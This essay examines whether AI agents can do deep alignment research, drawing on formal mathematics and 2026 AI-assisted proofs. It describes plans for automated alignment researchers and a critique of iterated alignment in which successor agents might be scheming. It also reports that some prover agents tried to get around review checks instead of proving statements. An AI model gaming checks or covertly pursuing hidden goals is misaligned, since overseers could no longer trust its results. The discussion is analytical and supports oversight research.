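# Whether AI agents can do deep alignment research or only its routine steps

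## The plan to automate alignment research and the comparison with formal mathematics

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking whether they do. It ranges from practical tasks, such as training a chatbot to stop flattering people, to questions that nobody yet knows how to state precisely, such as how to determine the goals of a system more capable than its overseers. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most advanced AI have planned to give much of this research to AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own by writing code, running experiments and reporting the results.

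Agents already do much of the routine work once someone has decided what to test and how to score it. It is much less clear whether they can decide what is worth testing, or work out what a word like "honest" should mean for a machine. If they cannot, the plan could produce a lot of research without making progress on the hardest problems.

Formal mathematics is a useful source of evidence. Mathematicians in that field write definitions, statements and proofs as computer code, and a program checks the proofs. Machines now produce these proofs on a large scale, while people still set, direct or vet most of the central definitions. Observers can therefore judge how well machines prove things separately from how well they choose what to prove, whereas alignment research usually mixes the two jobs.

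### What the laboratories plan

The best-known version of the plan is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), in which Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new team with four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The standard alignment technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Sutskever and Leike expected this technique to stop working once people could no longer judge the answers. They proposed to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the plan as training the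 automated researcher and then asking it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

That first automated researcher would itself need aligning. The team planned to develop a training method that still worked on tasks people find hard to judge, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. According to a footnote, a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Experts would therefore judge whether the team had succeeded, because there was no fixed test for it.

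The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but it never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Its work included a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The episode is poor evidence about the idea itself, because the team ran short of computing power and lost its leaders before it had built the automated researcher it planned.

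OpenAI kept the aim and announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher, which could also serve as an alignment researcher, by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this researcher would set its own research questions and need less human supervision than the intern. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the research organisation, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

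In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, explains why the company wants to automate alignment research in particular. He separates goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is the ability to hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, but it depends on generalisation, because a model must apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it trained on. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of this generalisation and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. At least one laboratory is therefore counting on automated researchers for theory as well as labour. He also observes that current training methods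 improve easily measured abilities faster than abilities that are hard to quantify, which is a problem for a plan that needs theory.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI increasingly builds AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that Claude, the company's model, can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. They are least certain about what would happen to alignment if AI systems designed their own successors. Capable and well-aligned models might find solutions that people have not, or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next.

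Google DeepMind's researchers have committed themselves less to automating alignment research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say automated research could plausibly speed up AI progress so much that people have very little calendar time to notice new problems, so their approach may involve AI doing more of the safety work. They say their approach does not primarily aim to build a system that can do safety research, though others could adapt it for that purpose.

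### How each generation would help align the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set out the scheme behind these plans step by step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute, and they describe the scheme in order to criticise it. They argue that it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything.

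Under the plan, many copies of one AI agent, Agent N, work with human researchers to study how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over a larger share of the research to the agents with each round.

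The structure resembles a proof by induction. The starting point must be sound, which means Agent 0 must not be scheming, and each step must be small enough that Agent N and the people working with it can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. Unlike the steps of a proof, however, each of these steps succeeds only with some probability. If each new agent has a 95% chance of being free of scheming, provided that all its predecessors were, the chance that ten successors in a row are free of it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

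The agents' work in this plan would change a great deal over time. Early on, they would improve scores on measures of alignment, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while people pick the targets, interpret the results and put together the safety assessment. Later, the agents would propose new research paradigms and new measures, and increasingly write the assessment themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. Carlsmith's milestone, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An agent that could only run experiments would fall well short of this.

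Researchers often call these kinds of work "crisp" and "fuzzy". Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge: nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right. Others cause trouble because people make systematic errors when judging them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many tasks of this second kind, because nobody can safely put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers must instead study proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, and judge how much the proxies reveal.

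### How a proof assistant separates definition, statement and proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write mathematics as code and have the proofs checked mechanically. The one that matters most here is Lean. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, describes its use as a short sequence: import the definitions and theorems you need from a library, write your statement in the Lean language, write a proof, and let Lean check it. The code keeps the parts visibly apart, as in this beginner's example from overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*:

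```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement comes after the colon. The proof goes after the `:=` sign, where the word `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof not yet supplied. The definitions of "2" and "=" are in the underlying libraries, not in these lines.

A small program called the kernel decides whether a proof in Lean is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having only the machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. Users rarely write proofs at that level of detail. They use tactics, which are commands that generate the detailed steps. The developers of Lean point out that the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic cannot make a bad proof pass. The same holds when the proof comes from an AI model. In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call the design a natural fit for AI-assisted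 mathematics because a small trusted checker examines proofs from a source that nobody needs to trust.

The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's has had at least one that affected soundness. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore sets out a stricter procedure for proofs that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes a "challenge" file containing the statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof. The untrusted party then submits a solution file. A tool called comparator checks that the statements in both files match exactly, along with every definition they use, that the solution uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernels accept the proofs. In its strictest mode, it runs several independently written kernels.

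These safeguards protect the proof but not the challenge file. The developers say explicitly that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant. To check the meaning, mathematicians rely on people, and above all on mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean. According to Rothgang, it holds about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. Some 770 people have contributed, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. Rothgang lists expert-audited definitions and statements among the library's core values, and warns that reviewers of a paper with fully checked proofs would still need to review its definitions.

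### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, showed in November 2026 how easily a statement can go wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he gives a two-line definition under the name "FermatsLastTheorem". The second line reads:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the line means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This is false, even though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and Lean compiles it without an error. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the statement fails whenever *a* = 0 and *b* = *c*. For example, 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, and adding the condition that *a* and *b* are greater than 0 fixes the line.

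Compiling means only that the symbols are defined and fit together grammatically. In this case the mistake would eventually come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof and the kernel would reject every attempt. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse. Suppose the statement covered only values of *n* that are both at least 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement would be automatically true, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of it under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

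Buzzard notes that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error in his two lines. Other statements are far harder to read. A recent proposal to state the Hodge conjecture (a major open problem in geometry) in Lean requires more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib, because mathlib does not yet contain the necessary definitions. Someone has to read those lines before a proof of the statement could count as a proof of the conjecture.

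Benchmarks in alignment research carry a similar risk. A test of honesty is a formal substitute for people's informal idea of honesty, and a model can pass the test without being honest. Mathematicians at least agree on what an informal theorem means before they formalize it.

### Problems that lack labour and problems that lack concepts

A problem is execution-limited if people accept its statement and its test of success, so that more skilled labour and computing could finish it. It is concept-limited if it has no accepted statement or no accepted test, so that progress needs a new or better definition. To sort most problems, a reader can ask whether the people working on the problem accept a statement of it, and whether someone competent in the field who doesn't know the authors' intentions could grade a proposed answer using that statement alone. If both answers are yes, the problem is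 execution-limited.

Fermat's Last Theorem was execution-limited by this test for more than 350 years, so an execution-limited problem can be hard. It can also require new ideas, since the eventual proof relied on whole theories that mathematicians built in the twentieth century. But the statement to be proved was fixed, and everyone could agree on whether a proof had succeeded.

Some alignment problems come close to this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks because public benchmarks for them exist. A stranger can run these benchmarks and get a score. The paper contrasts these failures with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. A stranger would have no independent way to check what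 the model knows. Scheming fails on the second question because, although it has a reasonably clear definition, no accepted test would settle whether a capable model is doing it.

The answer also depends on how the problem is worded. The same project might be described as "raise the score on this deception benchmark", which is execution-limited, or as "make the model honest", which is not. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws a related distinction between empirical research, which designs and runs experiments for a given notion of the aim, and conceptual research, which improves that notion and the ways of measuring it. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though in practice it is closely tied to the experiments and is often the hardest part of them. He thinks conceptual work is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress.

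How much this matters depends on how much of alignment research is held back by missing concepts. Favaro and Clark argue that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If alignment research is like that, agents that are good only at execution could do most of it. But if the bottleneck is a few missing definitions, those agents could work very fast for a long time without getting past it.

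### Three meanings of "deep"

People who argue about whether machines can do deep research often mean different things by "deep". It can mean proving something hard in terms that someone else has supplied, finding a good formal definition for a concept that people already understand informally, or inventing a new concept. One episode in recent mathematics involved all three.

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, proved a central theorem in condensed mathematics, a new framework for doing algebra with objects that also have a notion of nearness. The proof was so intricate that he admitted to "small lingering doubts" about it. Johan Commelin led a team that finished checking it in Lean in 2022. According to a presentation from the system's developers, Lean (2026), the team needed only minor corrections, and it verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The result was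 deep in the sense that its proof was hard. Rothgang lists it as a "fundamental lemma". A lemma is a proved statement that serves as a step towards other results, and it can be trivial or very hard to prove.

Before Lean could check anything, the team had to define the theorem's terms formally, which calls for a different skill. Two formal definitions of the same notion can be logically equivalent, yet one can make later proofs short while the other makes them very difficult. Much of a definition's quality lies in its interface, the set of basic lemmas that let later work use the definition without unfolding it. A subtly wrong definition can also introduce errors into everything built on it, as the zero does in Buzzard's example.

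Scholze and Dustin Clausen invented the framework itself. No checker could have shown in advance that these were the right objects to study. Mathematicians came to value the framework for what it let them do.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. The question was concept-limited, because nobody could have proved that no such procedure exists while "procedure" remained an informal word. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied an exact definition and used it to prove that the procedure is impossible. The theory of generalisation that Pachocki finds missing may be a problem of the same type, since a proof about whether a model's values will carry over to new situations first requires a definition of carrying over.

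## What machine provers have proved, from routine lemmas to open problems

For most of the history of proof assistants, machines proved only the easy steps. A person worked out the argument, broke it into small claims, and used an automatic tool to prove the tedious ones. In November 2026, an AI model working with one mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The results in between show how far machines can get when someone else has already chosen the statement to prove.

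### How proof search worked before language models

The best known of the older tools is Sledgehammer, which Lawrence Paulson and colleagues built in the 2000s for Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduces formal proof with a small goal: if *x* is a natural number and *x* < 2, then *x* + 3 < 5. A tool like Sledgehammer handles this goal in four steps.

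1. It selects lemmas. Isabelle's libraries hold many thousands of proved facts, too many to search through. A filter ranks them by the symbols they share with the goal, here "+" and "<", and keeps at most a few hundred. Later versions also learned from the lemmas that people had used in similar proofs.
2. It translates the goal and the selected lemmas into a simpler logic that specialised search programs can process.
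3. The search programs assume that the goal is false and combine facts until they reach a contradiction. One of the selected lemmas is that if *a* < *b*, then *a* + *c* < *b* + *c*. Putting in *x*, 2 and 3 gives *x* + 3 < 2 + 3, which is the same as *x* + 3 < 5. This contradicts the assumption, so the goal is true.
4. It hands the short list of useful lemmas back to Isabelle, which rebuilds the proof from them and checks it with its own kernel.

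Lean's tactics do similar jobs. `simp` repeatedly rewrites a goal using equations that library authors have marked as simplifications. `omega` settles statements about adding and comparing whole numbers, and `aesop` tries a set of rules and backtracks when one doesn't lead to a proof. A user can also name the lemma directly. Rammal and colleagues prove their small example in one line by applying the library lemma `Nat.add_lt_add_right` to the assumption that *x* < 2 and the number 3.

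Tools of this kind seldom find long proofs, because each extra step multiplies the number of combinations to try. They are also bad at coming up with intermediate claims that the library doesn't already contain. Most interesting proofs depend on such claims, so people had to supply them.

In 2023, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, ran a project to formalize a combinatorics result in Lean. He found the mathematically interesting parts comparatively easy to formalize, while the "technical obvious steps" took longest, according to *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

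### How an agent writes a proof

A language model can guess a whole proof at once, including the intermediate claims. The guess is often wrong, but Lean's compiler reports where the proof fails, and the model can try again.

Liu and colleagues use a simple form of this loop. The model sketches a plan, then writes the full statement and proof in Lean, and a server compiles the file. If there are errors, the program adds the failed code and error messages to the conversation and asks the model for a repair. It stops after two repairs. A proof that compiles must also pass a screen that rejects `sorry` and any new axiom, because a model could otherwise "prove" a lemma by assuming it.

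For harder goals, agents also split the problem. Suppose that an agent has to get from statement A to statement C, and its plan is to go through some statement B:

```
theorem step1 : A → B := by sorry
theorem step2 : B → C := by sorry
theorem main : A → C := fun h => step2 (step1 h)
```

The third line compiles even though both steps still lack proofs, so the agent can confirm that the steps combine as planned before it tries to prove them. It then treats each step as a separate goal and splits it again if necessary. If the first step turns out to be false, the agent looks for a different B. The mathematical idea in a proof is often the choice of B, which the older tools could rarely make.

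Rammal and colleagues, a team led from Meta, ran thousands of agents this way in a system called AutoformBot. An orchestrator agent reads a textbook and draws up a graph of tasks that places each theorem after the definitions it uses. Worker agents take on tasks as they become ready, each in its own copy of the code, and several may race on the same one. Reviewer agents inspect the results before the system merges them. When a task fails, another agent studies the attempt, writes down lessons that the next worker must read, and may break the task into smaller ones. The team used fresh agents to analyze failures because the orchestrator's answers got worse over dozens of planning rounds. The reviewers also had to catch workers that tried to get around the checks instead of proving the statement.

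The best public models of spring 2026 still depended heavily on quick, reliable feedback to prove theorems. Rammal and colleagues report that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 typically failed on their first attempt at a 20-line proof of a standard statement, but eventually succeeded when they had enough time and tools.

### Routine lemmas and whole textbooks

Liu and colleagues tested models on the kind of lemma that people used to leave to machines. They call these "folklore lemmas", facts that mathematicians use without comment but that mathlib does not contain. In their pipeline, a model reads a mathlib file and proposes lemmas that seem to be missing. A second stage discards those that appear false, a third repairs the code until the statements compile, and a fourth tries to prove them.

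The result was a benchmark of 4,028 statements and a library of 1,506 checked proofs. Mathlib has accepted a small selection of the proofs. Together, the tested models proved 37% of the statements, but no single model proved more than about 19%. These are low scores for routine facts. Liu and colleagues point out that success on MiniF2F, a set of problems at school-competition level, had meanwhile risen from 50% to 96%.

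The test conditions explain part of the gap. The models could not search the library and were allowed only two repairs, and the team ran GPT-5.1 only at its two lowest reasoning settings because the higher ones were too slow and expensive. Some of the statements were also wrong; the team audited a sample of the unproved ones and found that 78% were mathematically sound. Still, a lemma that is easy for a mathematician was not necessarily easy for a prover in 2025. The models also chose the statements themselves, which is unusual in this record. However, filling gaps next to existing library files is very different from choosing a research question.

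Rammal and colleagues worked on a larger scale, applying AutoformBot to 26 open-access textbooks in analysis, algebra, topology, combinatorics and probability. It produced a library called ATLAS, with over 45,000 declarations (definitions and theorems) in about 500,000 lines of Lean, compared with about 2.1 million lines in Mathlib. The team concluded that translating the core of graduate-level mathematics by machine had become technically and economically feasible. Experts soon found many errors in ATLAS, so AutoformBot achieved less than the library's size suggests.

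### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into checkable code, improved sharply over the summer of 2026. In early September Anthropic announced that a swarm of Claude agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, the agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines of code, roughly six times the length of mathlib. On 9 November Anthropic researchers said the same job now took 30 hours.

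This time experts accepted the result. Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, concluded that people would soon formalize new research as it appeared. Other large projects followed within weeks. The startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized, among other things, the Weil conjectures and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Johan Commelin, who now directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that the company had "done impressive things".

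In all these cases the agents translated arguments that people had already found. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and nobody seriously doubted it, so seven Lean experts, among them Buzzard and Commelin, think the 13 million lines probably have little lasting value. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal version of a theorem everyone already believes is useful only if people can do more mathematics with it, such as generalising it, connecting it to other fields and improving its concepts. Buzzard is therefore continuing his own formalization, which follows a more modern proof.

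Avigad and colleagues had already seen problems with AI formalization. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, a project that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to clean up the AI's code for the 8-dimensional case but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

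Formalization is more useful when people are unsure whether a proof is correct. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reported that a formal verification was complete by 10 November 2026.

### Problems that nobody had solved

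Finding a new proof is different from translating an old one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. Erdős expected that, among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart would grow only slightly faster than *n*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the disproof as the first time a language model had settled a fairly well-known open problem.

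Machine provers solved harder problems in the autumn. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In September OpenAI announced solutions that blow up. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but see little doubt that it is correct, because a Lean version came with it. Without that check, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust the proof.

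It is hard to say how much of the Navier–Stokes result came from the machine itself. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof at the time, and Williams notes that critics accused OpenAI of bullying them. Avigad and colleagues mention wider anger over where the ideas had come from and who deserved credit. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, who also used AI heavily, announced a stronger solution.

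The two had also worked with Matei Coiculescu on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks that month's results by how well people have "digested" them. He puts the Euler proof first because it exists both in Lean and in a form people can read. Navier–Stokes comes second and the Riemann hypothesis last.

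On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives the number of results as 377, most of which the model produced from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine reported that about a third came with formal proofs. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on fewer than one in ten. That is a very high rate for open problems, but the published list contains only the successes. Avigad and colleagues found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release, but also found that most of the written explanations were impenetrable and that many differed from the formal versions. OpenAI has retracted some of the results.

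In two other cases, experts worked more closely with the machine. Computer scientists had long assumed that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes at least about *n*² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes at least about *n*³. An internal Anthropic model refuted both assumptions, and in October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a simpler and stronger version of its proof. The exponents fall only to 1.9992 and 2.9995, a tiny improvement in practice, but many other results in the field depended on the two assumptions. In December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of statistical predictions in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the company's team of AI agents.

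### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum of 1/*n*ˢ over all positive whole numbers *n*, and mathematicians extend it to almost every complex number *s*. It has zeros at the negative even numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these remaining zeros determine how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected average.

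On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions. He published only Lean code, with no ordinary paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a page by a number theorist at the University of Waterloo.

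Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so checkers could compare the new theorem with a statement that Claude had not written. That same day, Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled, that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the result.

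The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the argument in three steps. It works with sums over the primes such as

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*,

where the sum runs over whole numbers *n* up to *y*. Λ(*n*) equals log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The first term adds up contributions from the primes, and the other two subtract their expected total. *G*(*y*) therefore measures how far the primes deviate from their average behaviour.

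The first step, by far the hardest, bounds the deviation. For any small number ε, the proof builds a combination of such sums that stays below about *x* to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout certain ranges, which can be arbitrarily far out. The second step uses this bound to rule out zeros with a real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part β would add a wave to the sum with a height of roughly *y* to the power β, which would exceed the bound for small enough ε. The third step uses the known symmetry of the zeros across the line where the real part is 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

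The proof combines several large existing theories to get the ceiling. One of its main tools is the theta lift, a standard way of turning a highly symmetric function of one kind into a function of another kind. The idea behind the proof goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. He constructed an auxiliary function that vanishes many times over at the points he wanted to count. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times over, so Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, with each lift standing in for one more order of vanishing.

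Alpöge and Claude collaborated on the work, and Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a new setting where they might work together again. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a part of the theory where he is not a specialist.

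It is still uncertain whether the proof contains new concepts. In March 2026 Tao had said that a problem like this would probably require a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it mainly recombines existing tools. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, also thinks it needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching further ahead than any person could.

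Zador says that he isn't a mathematician and that he relied on an automatic analysis of the text and code. The comparison with Deep Blue also doesn't fit the chain of theta lifts well, because that step transfers an idea from one area to another and may well be the sort of new connection Tao had in mind. Williams is more cautious and thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say what new ideas it contains.

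### Correct proofs that few people understand

Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). Some mathematicians think a result has little value when no one knows why it is true. Henry Cohn had argued this two months earlier in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026).

Cohn argues that academic mathematics aims at understanding, not just answers. Understanding also matters in practice, he says, because people who lack it usually can't tell what they need to know, so an outsider rarely asks the question whose answer would help most. He adds that a discovery becomes useful only after others have absorbed it, which takes an enormous collective effort. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other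 mathematicians have not been able to understand it.

He contrasts this with Viazovska's solution to a sphere-packing problem that he had tried to solve for many years. Her solution gave him and others new lines of work. He thinks AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and he writes that "writing down an impenetrable solution is barely progress at all". He says the models produce messy, needlessly complicated arguments, and that cleaning these up is unpleasant work for which the profession gives little credit.

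De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition, AI has not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. The definition may be a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but the machine still showed that the hypothesis follows from the axioms. Several independent checkers have confirmed the result, which nobody had managed to show before November.

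Cohn's argument is harder to answer, and he accepts that machine-made solutions may be correct and contain important new ideas. The best reply is that some of them have already led to further mathematics. Avigad and colleagues, who share many of his worries, cite OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on how densely the zeros of the zeta function can lie. They judge that both contributed to understanding, and other mathematicians have built on them. Human experts also worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

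AI has also begun to help clean up proofs. Alpöge at first said the written version of his proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. Alpöge also said that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed this on 25 November, five days after the announcement, when they used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version.

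A shorter proof still needs to be explained. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument, meant to be readable by number theorists. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the main inequality to thirteen separate hypotheses, none of which it fully proved. Lean had already checked the complete argument, so these gaps are in the guide, not in the proof. McBurnett quotes Tao as wanting each result to get "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less weight to being first to solve a problem and more to digesting the solution.

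### Whether "only easy lemmas" still describes the provers

The old description of what provers can do is out of date. Until recently, one could defend it by arguing that the famous problems AI had solved happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who rejects that defence because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Experts had expected the proof to take longer. Williams recalls that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Past limits proposed for provers have held up badly, which is a reason to be cautious about new ones.

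People had already written down and accepted the statement of every famous problem that machines solved in 2026. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, Erdős made his conjecture in the 1940s, and the Clay Mathematics Institute published an official version of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. In the terms of the previous section, these problems were execution-limited, and solving them was deep in the sense that the proofs were hard. None of these cases has yet produced a machine-made concept that mathematicians have taken up for its own sake, as they took up condensed mathematics.

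That absence is weak evidence that machines can't invent such concepts. The theorems in Alpöge's original release depend on nearly 1.5 million declarations, many of them definitions or lemmas that Claude introduced. Some of these may be valuable ideas, but nobody will know until people, or better-directed machines, have worked out which parts of the proof are essential.

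## Machine-written definitions under expert review

An agent that proves a long theorem has to write definitions as well as proofs, because the argument uses objects that the library does not yet contain. Lean does not check whether those definitions capture the intended ideas or whether anyone could build on them, so an expert has to read the code.

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) describe one such review in detail. After an agent proved a graduate-level theorem, an expert reviewed the agent's definitions. The agent then revised the code, and the expert reviewed it again.

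### One theorem, reviewed twice

The theorem is Alexander Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which concerns sheaf cohomology. A sheaf assigns data to each region of a space so that matching pieces glue together. Cohomology attaches to the sheaf a sequence of groups numbered from 0. The groups from number 1 upwards measure how data that fits together locally can fail to fit together across the whole space. Grothendieck proved that, for a kind of space common in algebraic geometry, every group numbered above the dimension of the space is zero.

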